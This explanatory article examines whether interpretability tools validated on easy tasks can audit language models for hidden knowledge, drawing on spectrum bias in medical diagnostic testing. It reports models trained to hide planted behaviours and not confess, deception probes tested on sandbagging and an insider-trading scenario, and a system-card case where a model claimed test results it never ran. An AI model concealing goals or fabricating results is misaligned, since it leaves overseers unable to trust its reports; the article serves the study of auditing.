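# Interpretability Tools Validated on Easy Tasks and Used to Audit Models for Hidden Knowledge

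## What does it mean to audit a model for hidden knowledge, and how are the tools tested?

An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for hidden or unintended knowledge, aims or behaviour. Auditors can question a language model and read its replies, but the model may have hidden knowledge, which is information that it acts on but does not state, or denies having, when asked. Auditors can also use interpretability tools, which examine activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers often test these tools on easy tasks with known answers, but developers now use them to look for things that nobody knows in advance. It is an open question whether success on the easy tasks is evidence that the tools can find hidden knowledge.

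*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that can both classify text and look for hidden knowledge. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about the activations of another model, the target model. To classify a film review, researchers run the target model on the review, copy its activations into a prompt for the oracle, and add the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle receives these numbers but not the review, and answers yes or no. To test for hidden knowledge, the researchers use a target model with extra training to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it gives hints towards a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never says it. They take activations from a conversation in which the word does not occur and ask the oracle for the word. In a real audit, the question would be broader,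 such as "what is this model concealing?"

The mechanics are the same in both tasks, but the answers are in different places. The answer to the sentiment question is in the film review, so anyone who reads the review can give it. The word "gold" never appears in the Taboo conversation and exists only in the target model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. A tool that only reconstructed the review from the activations, a shortcut known as text inversion, could therefore score very well on sentiment but would be no help in finding the secret word.

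The tasks also differ in how many answers are possible. A yes-or-no question has two, so a guess is right about half the time, while a secret word could be almost any noun. An auditor of a real model does not even know that the secret is a word. It might be a loyalty, a belief about the user, or a habit of cheating on tests, and there might be no secret at all. Film reviews come with labels that anyone can use to score a tool, but nobody has such labels for a model that a company is about to release.

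A model may also have been trained not to reveal what it knows. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in a set of models and found that the models often confessed when asked directly. They judged this unrealistic as practice for auditing a model that might hide its faults competently, so they trained the models not to confess. Models can also fail to report information for more innocent reasons. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to name the native language of an essay's writer. Under most phrasings of the question, it did better when it worked from descriptions of its own activations than when it worked from the essay. The model had not been trained to conceal anything, but it apparently had information that it could not use in an answer.

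### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, so even a short conversation yields thousands of lists, and a tool's user has to choose which to read. Karvonen and colleagues read from a layer halfway through the model. They used a single token position near the end of the text for their classification tests and every position in the prompt when looking for secrets.

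A white-box tool reads or changes a model's activations or weights. A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Black-box methods include ordinary questioning and cruder tricks such as prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. They matter as a comparison for white-box tools because an auditor who can get the secret by asking cleverly doesn't need to read activations.

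Three older white-box tools recur throughout the research. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a label. To build a probe for sentiment, a researcher collects activations from many reviews whose sentiment is known and fits a function that separates the positive ones from the negative. Probes are of limited use in an audit because they need labeled examples. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a probe as a comparison for one of their tests, on facts about fictional people, but they often had only three to five instances of a given fact, too few to train on.

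The logit lens needs no labels. A language model's final step turns the last layer's activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to a middle layer's activations and lists the highest-scoring words. It is better suited to finding a secret that is a single word than, for example, a tendency to flatter.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers train it on unlabelled activations, then attach a description to each feature. The output is a long list that somebody has to sift. The SAE tool in AuditBench computes the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 generic prompts, then discards the positions where a language model finds no common theme among those features.

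Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce readable prose. An NLA is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text. Oracles are both trained and tested on easy tasks. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training recipe combines binary classification, a set of conversational questions and predicting nearby text. A good score on a new classification task therefore shows that the oracle can do tasks similar to those it was trained on.

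### Three kinds of test

To score any of these tools, researchers need ground truth, an answer they know independently of the tool. The simplest source is a classification benchmark, a set of texts with labels, such as reviews marked positive or negative, or statements marked true or false. The researcher runs the target model on each text, applies the tool to the activations and counts how often the tool's answer matches the label. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on seven such datasets and tested them on seven others, including news topics and language identification. The labels are plentiful and easy to get, but they describe the text. Even from a true-or-false label, a researcher learns only whether the statement is true, not whether the target model believes it. An auditor looking for a false belief or a lie would care most about the cases where the two differ.

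A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known hidden fact or behaviour, which gives them a ground truth for scoring audits. The Taboo models are a small example and AuditBench is a large one, with 56 models that each have one of 14 behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of the models on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which displayed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it. To train the models not to confess, they used an automated attacker to extract confessions, had another language model rewrite the replies without the admission, and trained on the rewritten replies.

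The auditor in AuditBench is an AI agent. It questions a model, uses the tools the researchers have given it, and then makes ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if a judge model finds the planted behaviour among the ten. A tool's uplift is how much more often the agent succeeds with the tool than without it. This differs from the accuracy of the tool's output. Sheshadri and colleagues found tools that produced good evidence on their own but did not help the agent.

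The makers of a model organism know what they trained into it, but not exactly what its activations contain. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people. The models answered open-ended questions about these people with over 80% accuracy, but their accuracy fell almost to chance when the same facts came up as yes-or-no questions. If a tool misses a fact like that, the tool may be at fault, or the activations may not contain the fact in any stable form. The AuditBench success rate also doesn't measure how often the same agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none, because all 56 AuditBench models have one.

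*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests tools on behaviour that arises in ordinary models. The researchers sampled 30 responses to each of many prompts and had an investigator model flag anything unexpected. An agent then ran five to 15 experiments on each oddity, editing the prompt, sampling again and measuring how the frequency of the behaviour changed. For example, if the model Gemma makes a coding error because some parameter names misled it, renaming them should prevent the error. A tool passes if an agent equipped with it predicts the effects of such edits better than an agent that has only the transcript. The measured effects serve as the ground truth. The pipeline also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but the researchers do not treat these explanations as correct, because a language model produced them and many are probably incomplete or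 partly wrong.

Measured effects are more relevant to an auditor than labels on reviews are, but they still do not establish what a model knew or intended when it acted.

Researchers also disagree about which tasks are proxies (tasks with known answers that stand in for the ones the tool is wanted for) and which are the real ones. The activation oracle paper treats Taboo as a downstream auditing task, a hard task that training on easy ones is supposed to prepare the tool for. Bazzani and Mossing, writing about a year later, list a variant of Taboo among their "simple proxy tasks" and reserve the term auditing evaluation for harder tests. One of these, on misleading hints, shows how a small change in design can alter what a test measures. The target model answers multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks one of the options. In an earlier version of the test, the tool had to reveal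 whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing put the square on the right answer 30 times and then on a wrong one. If the model gets that last question wrong, the tool has to reveal whether the square was the reason. They determine whether it was by removing the misleading square and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Proxy tasks in earlier explainability research

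Concern about proxies predates language model auditing. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. Human-grounded evaluation tests lay people on a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from its explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal proxy, such as how few terms a model contains. They thought this last level was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model being evaluated.

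They listed which proxies suit which real applications as an open problem. They outlined a way to find out by filling in a large table, with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, then looking for patterns that predict the values of the empty cells. They acknowledged that filling in each cell would require an evaluation in a real application, which makes this difficult.

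Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, directly compared a proxy task with a decision-making task. Participants looked at 24 pictures of plates of food. A simulated AI classified each plate by whether fat made up more than a given share of its nutrients, and was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation available.

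On the proxy task, people trusted the AI that showed example plates more, and 62% preferred it. On the real task, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. The accuracy results are more telling. On the proxy task, accuracy was 64% with either style of explanation. On the real task, when the AI was wrong and help therefore mattered, people answered correctly 63% of the time with example plates but only 48% with ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision but can skip it when judging a plate of food.

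They repeated both experiments and got the same main results. However, the experiments studied how online workers used explanations with a simulated AI, and did not involve activations. They show that a sensible-looking proxy can fail to predict performance on the task it stands for. Only experiments on the tools themselves can show whether sentiment or Taboo fails in this way as a proxy for auditing.

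### Use in published audits

Companies that release large models publish system cards, which report the tests they ran before release, and in 2026 some of those tests already involve reading activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the use of NLAs in the pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. One aim was to find out whether a model suspected that it was being tested but didn't say so. The NLA output suggested such suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of the real conversations that users had agreed to share. We would expect a gap of that size if NLAs detect real suspicion, but a tool that responded only to the look of the text might produce a similar gap, because benchmark problems look different from ordinary chats. Anthropic warns that NLA explanations can be wrong, and says that its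 researchers read them for recurring themes and try to corroborate their findings by other methods.

The practice has since become routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes an AI investigator that uses an NLA to search transcripts for places where the model's internal state differs from or goes beyond what it wrote. Monitoring had already flagged these transcripts as concerning, and most came from an early version of the model. In one, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no means of running code in that session. The NLA produced phrases such as "never actually ran it in the session" at the words "wins decisively". The card presents this as a case of the model knowingly making up a result. Anthropic concluded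 that neither this nor the other patterns it found pointed to a significant misalignment concern. The card for the next version also has a white-box section, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The browser game is a useful case because the tool's contribution can be isolated. A careful reader of the transcript could work out that the test runs never happened, since the model had no way to run them. The NLA adds the claim that the model was aware of this, and there is no label to check that claim against. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, write in their study of prompt edits that system cards typically use these tools where no ground truth is available, and that most of the case studies do not compare the findings with what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. They call their own test a proxy for that reason. Diagnostic medicine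 has long dealt with the same gap between trial and use, and requires the maker of a test to show its accuracy for an intended use, meaning a stated purpose, population and setting.

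## Why can a medical test look accurate in one group of patients and fail in another?

Researchers usually try out a new medical test on people whose condition they already know. It often does worse when doctors use it on people who haven't been diagnosed. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a test can look more accurate than it is if the study includes too narrow a range of people, either with the disease or without it. Researchers now call this error spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein's examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen blood test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, which had both seemed promising and then disappointed. Spectrum bias matters for interpretability tools because researchers also test them on cases with known answers.

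### Measures of accuracy

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers compare its results with a reference standard, the best available way to establish who has the disease, such as a biopsy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Neither figure means much alone, since a test that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity.

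A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely it is that the result is right. The positive predictive value is the share of people with positive results who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of people with negative results who do not have it. Both depend heavily on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the disease.

Likelihood ratios connect the two kinds of measure. The positive likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (one minus the specificity). If a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.05, or 18, so a positive result is 18 times as common among people with the disease as among people without it. The negative likelihood ratio compares the two groups' rates of negative results in the same way. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening,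 and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a doctor can multiply the odds of disease before the test by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it.

For tests that give a score instead of a yes or no, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random person with the disease scores higher than a random person without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC does not depend on how common the disease is, but it does depend on which people are compared.

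Doctors have long known that a test's predictive values change with the prevalence of the disease, but many treated sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of the test. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (Barton, Ethier and colleagues, 2017) traces this view to an early and influential article by Ledley and Lusted, and uses rheumatoid arthritis to show why it is wrong. Suppose 80% of patients with the disease have an antibody called rheumatoid factor in their blood. A perfect test for the factor would then have a sensitivity of 80% for the disease. But in juvenile arthritis the factor is more common when the disease starts later, so the same test would have a lower sensitivity in younger patients.

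### Why extreme cases make a test look better

Many diseases come in degrees. In one example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a person has diabetes if their true fasting blood glucose is at least 7.0 millimoles per litre. Every measurement has some error. A person whose true level is 12 will test positive even if the reading is off by one, but a person at 7.3 may well test negative, and a person at 6.7 may test positive. Most mistakes therefore involve people close to the cut-off, so a test's sensitivity and specificity depend on how many of them the study includes.

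Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a test in two populations, in each of which 20% of people had a disease. When the distribution of people's true levels had a single peak, with many people near the cut-off, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the sick and the healthy formed two separate peaks, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%.

Researchers can easily create two separate humps by accident. In a case-control study, they recruit people with the disease from one place, often a hospital, and people without it from another. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter by Thomas Newman and Michael Kohn, describes the extreme version as comparing the "sickest of the sick" with the "wellest of the well". Severe cases raise the measured sensitivity because few of them are near the cut-off. Healthy controls raise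 the measured specificity for the same reason, and because they don't have other diseases that might trigger the test. For example, heart failure raises blood levels of B-type natriuretic peptide, but kidney failure can too. A study that used healthy volunteers as controls would miss the false positives that kidney patients produce.

A pregnancy test would look very accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most of the pregnant women are well into pregnancy and most of the other women are friends or relatives who came with them. Few of the women there would be in the first weeks, when pregnancy is harder to detect.

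The bias can also make a test look worse than it is. If a study has unusually many mild cases, it will understate sensitivity, and if many of its controls almost have the disease, it will understate specificity. A critic who says a study's patients were unrepresentative still has to say whether that made the test look better or worse.

### The arithmetic of case mix and prevalence

Suppose that we divide the people who have a disease into subgroups. The test's overall sensitivity is the average of its sensitivities in the subgroups, weighted by each subgroup's share of the cases:

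overall sensitivity = (share₁ × sensitivity₁) + (share₂ × sensitivity₂) + …

The shares add up to one. The same formula gives overall specificity if we divide up the people who do not have the disease.

The UCSF chapter gives a real example from ultrasound scans at 13 weeks of pregnancy, where a missing nasal bone is a sign of Down syndrome. The bone was missing in 229 of 333 fetuses with Down syndrome, a sensitivity of 69%, but in 95 of 295 fetuses with other chromosomal abnormalities, or 32%. Doctors use the scan to decide whether to do a more invasive test, which they would want to do for any of these conditions, so the combined sensitivity of 52% (324 of 628) is more useful. According to *Spectrum bias*, an article on what the problem means for general practitioners, studies tend to report averages like this across broad populations, while a doctor usually needs the figure for a particular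 subgroup.

Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases and 45% of mild ones, and its specificity is always 95%. In a hospital study where 90% of cases are severe, its overall sensitivity is (0.9 × 95%) + (0.1 × 45%) = 90%. In a local clinic where 20% of cases are severe, its sensitivity is (0.2 × 95%) + (0.8 × 45%) = 55%. The test has not changed, but it misses 45% of cases in the clinic, compared with 10% in the hospital, because more of the clinic's cases are mild.

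Now keep the clinic's mix of cases and lower the prevalence. The table shows what happens when the clinic tests 10,000 people.

| Prevalence | People with the disease | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,750 | 250 | 92% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 55% |
| 1% | 100 | 55 | 495 | 10% |

At a prevalence of 1%, nine out of ten positive results are wrong, even though the specificity is 95%. The likelihood ratio is a quicker way to get the same answer. It is 0.55 divided by 0.05, or 11, and multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 11 gives odds of 1 to 9. The negative predictive value at this prevalence is 99.5%, but 99% of the people were free of the disease before testing, and the test missed 45 of the 100 who had it.

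Adjusting a study's accuracy figures for local prevalence isn't enough, because a test's sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical doctor choosing a test for bacterial infections. One report compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have a bacterial infection, these figures imply that a positive result is right 78% of the time. Another report evaluates the same test in the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which imply that a positive result is right only 50% of the time. The doctor used the correct prevalence in both calculations, but the case-control figures from the first report were wrong for the doctor's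 patients.

Prevalence and case mix often change together. The UCSF chapter compares tests for iron deficiency in the United States and Tanzania. The deficiency is more common in Tanzania and probably more severe, so signs such as pallor are likely to be more sensitive there. They could also be less specific, because malaria and HIV also make children pale. Higher prevalence can also accompany milder disease. If a region screens intensively for prostate cancer, it will find many small tumours that a doctor could not feel, so physical examination will appear less sensitive there.

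### How large the errors are in real studies

In 1999 Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies of diagnostic accuracy to see how design flaws affected the results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) reports that case-control designs overstated the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one, about threefold. Sensitivity and specificity would be overstated by less. For example, a test with 80% for both has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16, and raising both to about 87% would triple it to 48. The error is still serious, because the false positive rate would look like 13% when it was really 20%.

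The threefold figure is an average over many tests, and some effects are much larger. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of those without. The UCSF chapter compares studies of a bedside ultrasound scan for blood clots in the legs. Two studies with a total of 146 patients, chosen for convenience, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. Another study enrolled 183 consecutive patients, required the person scanning to give a definite answer even when the image was ambiguous, and found 70% and 89%. Newman and Kohn suspect that the earlier studies had left out the ambiguous scans.

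These comparisons involve different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, avoided this problem by measuring the effect within a single set of blood samples. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, developers of antibody tests had compared blood from patients with confirmed infections, some of them in hospital, with blood taken before the pandemic. Einhauser and colleagues had 856 samples from a random survey of residents of a German county, weighted to represent all 4,185 participants. Their reference standard was a laboratory measurement of how well each sample blocked a harmless stand-in for the virus from infecting cells. They calculated the accuracy of several antibody tests, then removed the 241 samples with intermediate measurements and recalculated it.

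| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, clear-cut samples only | Specificity, all samples | Specificity, clear-cut samples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| In-house test | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

The tests were the same in both calculations, but removing the intermediate samples made the YHLO test appear to miss 4% of positive samples instead of 15%. The results without those samples were close to the manufacturers' own figures. Einhauser and colleagues had chosen the range to remove in advance and did the analysis only once, so they did not search for a dramatic example. Specificity barely changed, perhaps because most people who had never had the virus had results far from the cut-off. *A systematic review classifies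 sources of bias and variation* similarly reports that design flaws and differences between patients generally affect sensitivity more than specificity.

The same problem occurs outside medicine. Police in the United States train officers to examine drivers and judge whether drugs have impaired them. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) assessed the research that prosecutors most often cite to support these judgements. In a laboratory study, volunteers took the same drugs at different doses, and officers were less accurate at the lower dose for every drug tested this way. The accuracy figures that the study highlighted came from doses three and six times the usual prescription level.

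One field study reported that when specialist officers said a driver had taken drugs, they were right 94% of the time. But other officers had already arrested these drivers and screened them for obvious impairment, and 94% of the sample had drugs in their blood. The specialists said that all 173 drivers had taken something. As Kane points out, officers who decided by tossing a coin would also have been right 94% of the time when they said "drugs". The figure measured how common drugs were among the arrested drivers, and was not evidence that the examination added anything.

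### Spectrum effects and spectrum biases

Researchers do not all use the terms "spectrum effect" and "spectrum bias" in the same way. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because tests really do perform differently in different groups, and a figure can be correct for the group in which it was measured. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, define a spectrum effect as any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups. They call it a spectrum bias if it also changes the likelihood ratios, because a doctor who used the wrong group's figures would then misjudge a patient's chance of having the disease.

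They applied this distinction to cervical smear tests from 1,781 women. Among women attending for routine screening, the test had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. Among women at a referral clinic, most of whom had the disease, sensitivity was 93% but specificity was only 60%. The clinic's patients had all had abnormal smears before, so those without the disease were hard to tell apart from those with it. This is a spectrum bias because the positive likelihood ratio differed between the groups, at 12.3 in screening and 2.3 in the clinic. About 5% of the screened women had the disease, so a screened woman with a positive smear had roughly a 40% chance of having it. A doctor who applied the clinic's ratio to her would have estimated about 12%.

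Part of the difference arose because the people reading the smears knew the women's histories. When they did not, the test's specificity at the clinic rose from 60% to 77%, and Elie and Coste no longer found that the setting independently affected the likelihood ratios. Readers who knew that a woman had been referred were apparently more likely to judge her smear abnormal.

Elie and Coste gave age as an example of an effect without a bias. Age affected sensitivity or specificity in the ordinary readings, but after adjusting for other factors they found no effect on the likelihood ratios. However, for a yes-or-no test that does better than chance, the two likelihood ratios together determine the sensitivity and specificity, so if either of those changes, at least one likelihood ratio must change too. In practice, an effect without a bias is one whose influence on the likelihood ratios is too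 small to detect or to matter. Elie and Coste suspect that the strong effect of the setting masked an effect of age.

For someone choosing a tool, the most useful meaning is the original one, which is that the measured accuracy is wrong for the cases the tool will be used on. The researcher can report a correct number, and the error occurs when someone else applies that number to a different group.

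### The same elements in an audit

In an alignment audit, the tool is the test and the patient is a target model or a passage of its output. A severe case is a model whose secret strongly influences its activations. The Taboo models are plausible examples, because their extra training centred on one word and every hint they give depends on it. A mild case might be a model that slightly favours its developer's products in a few conversations out of thousands, as a side effect of ordinary training. If a tool could find nearly all the severe cases and hardly any of the mild ones, its overall sensitivity could take almost any value, depending on how many of each the researchers included.

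The simplest equivalent of a healthy control is an ordinary model with no secret, which is easy to obtain but tests very little. More useful controls would be models that resemble a deceptive model without being one, as a kidney patient's blood can resemble that of a patient with heart failure. Such a model might play a liar at a user's request, repeat a falsehood it has learned as true, or write an essay about concealment. A study whose controls did none of these things would not reveal that a tool flags them all as deception.

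Anthropic compared how often a model seemed to suspect it was being tested when it worked on coding problems and when it took part in real conversations. This comparison is structured like a case-control study, because the two sets of text came from different sources, as did the ear, nose and throat patients and the orthopaedic patients. A stronger comparison would use problems from the same source, some of which made the model suspicious and some of which did not, but someone would need to know which problems made it suspicious.

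That knowledge would be the reference standard. For a model organism, it is the record of what the researchers trained into the model. This record has the same weakness as the reference standards in the drug studies, which were the dose a volunteer had received in the laboratory study and a blood or urine test in the field studies. Neither measured whether the person was impaired, and the training record doesn't measure how the training affected the model.

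When auditors examine a released model, they also risk using a tool's output to help establish the correct answer against which they judge the tool. The UCSF chapter calls this incorporation bias. One of its examples is a standard definition of acute pancreatitis, which requires two of three features. One of the three is a high level of amylase or lipase in the blood, so studies that use the definition to evaluate amylase and lipase tests tend to make those tests look good. Similarly, if an auditor concluded from a tool's output that a model knew it was making up a result, and then counted the case as a success for the tool, the tool would be correct by definition.

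A related problem arises if auditors investigate only the passages a tool flags. Two of the drug studies tested blood or urine almost only when an officer had said drugs were present, so the researchers could not count the drivers whom officers had wrongly cleared. An auditor who works this way can count a tool's false alarms but not the secrets it misses.

Prevalence is the share of audited models, or of examined passages, with something to find. In AuditBench it is 100%. Nobody knows what it is among models that companies are about to release. It also depends on whether the auditor counts models or passages. Suppose a tool with a specificity of 99% examines 10,000 positions in a transcript, and the model is concealing something at ten of them. The tool will raise about 100 false alarms and at most ten true ones. A tool that works well enough to classify film reviews, where about half may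 be positive, could still give an auditor mostly false leads.

### Where the medical analogy fails

Spectrum bias concerns different cases of the same disease, as when a diabetes test that has been tried only on severe cases is used on mild ones. Positive sentiment in a film review and hidden knowledge differ in kind. In terms of the formula, cases of hidden knowledge have a share of zero in a sentiment benchmark, so the tool's sensitivity to them could be anything from 0% to 100% without affecting the score. We can reweight accuracy figures to fit a new mix of cases only if we have measured every subgroup in that mix. A researcher who relies on a sentiment benchmark to justify using the tool on hidden knowledge therefore needs some further reason to think that it works the same way on both.

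Unlike a tumour, a model may also change in response to attempts to read it. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, direct questioning detected the same behaviours less often. A developer who trained a model until an interpretability tool stopped raising alarms might make that tool less sensitive too, perhaps without intending to. A company couldn't then rely on last year's accuracy figures, even if this year's models had the same kinds of secrets. The drug studies are a closer parallel than most of medicine because a driver can lie to an officer. But the officers also heard confessions, which an auditor may not get. Kane counted 434 confessions in one field study, against 682 predictions of a drug, and suggests that many of the correct predictions may have come from the confessions rather than the physical examination.

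Sensitivity also requires a named condition, which an open-ended audit does not have. Even a fairly narrow category can be too broad for a single figure. In one of the field studies, the officers' sensitivity was 91% for the drug PCP and 19% for cocaine, and Kane argues that no single number for "drugs" could describe both. "Hidden behaviour" is a much broader category, and auditors cannot list everything in it. AuditBench allows ten predictions, which is a reasonable way to score an open question, but an audit can pass with nine of them wrong. There is also no obvious way to count the things the agent correctly did not suspect, and specificity cannot be calculated without that count.

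Finally, an auditor may have no reference standard, as is the case for many psychiatric diagnoses. The UCSF chapter recommends asking what decision the test is meant to inform, then looking for whatever predicts how patients respond to treatment. The prompt-editing experiments by Karvonen and colleagues similarly rely on measured effects instead of a diagnosis.

Another approach is latent class analysis, which treats the true condition as unknown and infers it from the pattern of agreement among several tests. When Einhauser and colleagues tried this with their antibody tests, the inferred results agreed well with the laboratory measurements but were no better than the best single test. In its usual form, the method assumes that the tests err independently, but interpretability tools that read the same activations probably don't. If an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder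 both respond to the wording of a prompt instead of to what the model knows, they may agree and both be wrong.

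## Do probes that separate true from false statements also detect deliberate deception?

A linear probe can often separate true sentences from false ones by reading a language model's activations. Auditors would like to use such probes to detect when a model is lying, which is harder because a false sentence is a lie only if the model believes something else, and a deliberate deception also has a purpose. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether probes trained on simple material can detect lies that models tell for more complicated reasons.

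### How a linear probe works

A researcher starts with labelled examples, such as several hundred statements about which country a city is in, half of them false. The researcher runs the target model on each statement and saves the activation from one layer at one token, usually near the end. Let h stand for this list of numbers, and let y be 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give the standard formula:

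P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in w, sums the results, and adds a constant b. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2 becomes 0.88. Training adjusts the weights until false statements get high probabilities and true ones get low ones. A cruder version skips training and sets w to the average activation for false statements minus the average for true ones. Either way, the researcher then measures the AUROC on new statements.

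If the AUROC is 0.99, the activations must contain information that correlates with truth in sentences like these, and a weighted sum must be enough to extract it. But the probe may be detecting how familiar a sentence is instead of whether it is true, since true sentences about cities are probably also more common in the model's training text. Moustafa and colleagues cite Bürger and colleagues, who found that linear probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negated, as in "The sky is not blue".

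How well a probe detects deception depends even on the format of its training statements. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, trained a probe on bare statements about cities and Spanish translations, then used it to separate a chat model's honest answers from false ones it gave while playing a character. The AUROC was 0.63. It rose to 0.90 when they presented the same training statements as replies in a chat and read the activation at the end of the reply.

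### Searching for truth without labels

Labels are a problem if the aim is to learn what a model knows and people do not. Burns and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that does without them, called contrast-consistent search. It writes out each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Only one version can be true, so a probe that tracks truth should give the two versions probabilities that add up to one. The method looks for a probe p that makes this quantity as small as possible, on average, over many questions:

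[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one. The second penalises the uninformative solution of giving both versions a probability of 0.5.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features meet this condition. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of any question that mentions an animal, and do the reverse for all other questions. The two probabilities always add up to one and are never 0.5, so both penalties are zero, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

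A linear probe could not compute every such property, so the proof alone does not show that the method fails in practice. But Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments in which unsupervised methods, including this one, found the most prominent feature in the activations instead of knowledge. They expected later unsupervised methods to have similar problems, such as confusing what a model knows with what a character it is simulating knows. Most later work on lie detection has gone back to using labels, but this confusion has persisted.

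### From instructed dishonesty to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a simple contrast. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to be either honest or dishonest, then gave it part of a factual statement. The statement was worded the same way in both cases, so the probe had to learn the effect of the instruction. They then tested the probe on more realistic deception. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip and may trade on it against company policy. Its boss then asks whether it had inside information. Other tests involved role-played deception and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation.

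They reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. When the probe was set to flag only 1% of ordinary chat replies, they found that it caught at least 96% of deceptive ones, which is a more useful measure for a monitor than AUROC. They still considered this performance too weak for a robust defence, and warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the share caught.

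The warning was justified. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and could match the published figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive replies caught on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73%. The correction changes the threshold but not the ranking of replies, so it does not affect the AUROC.

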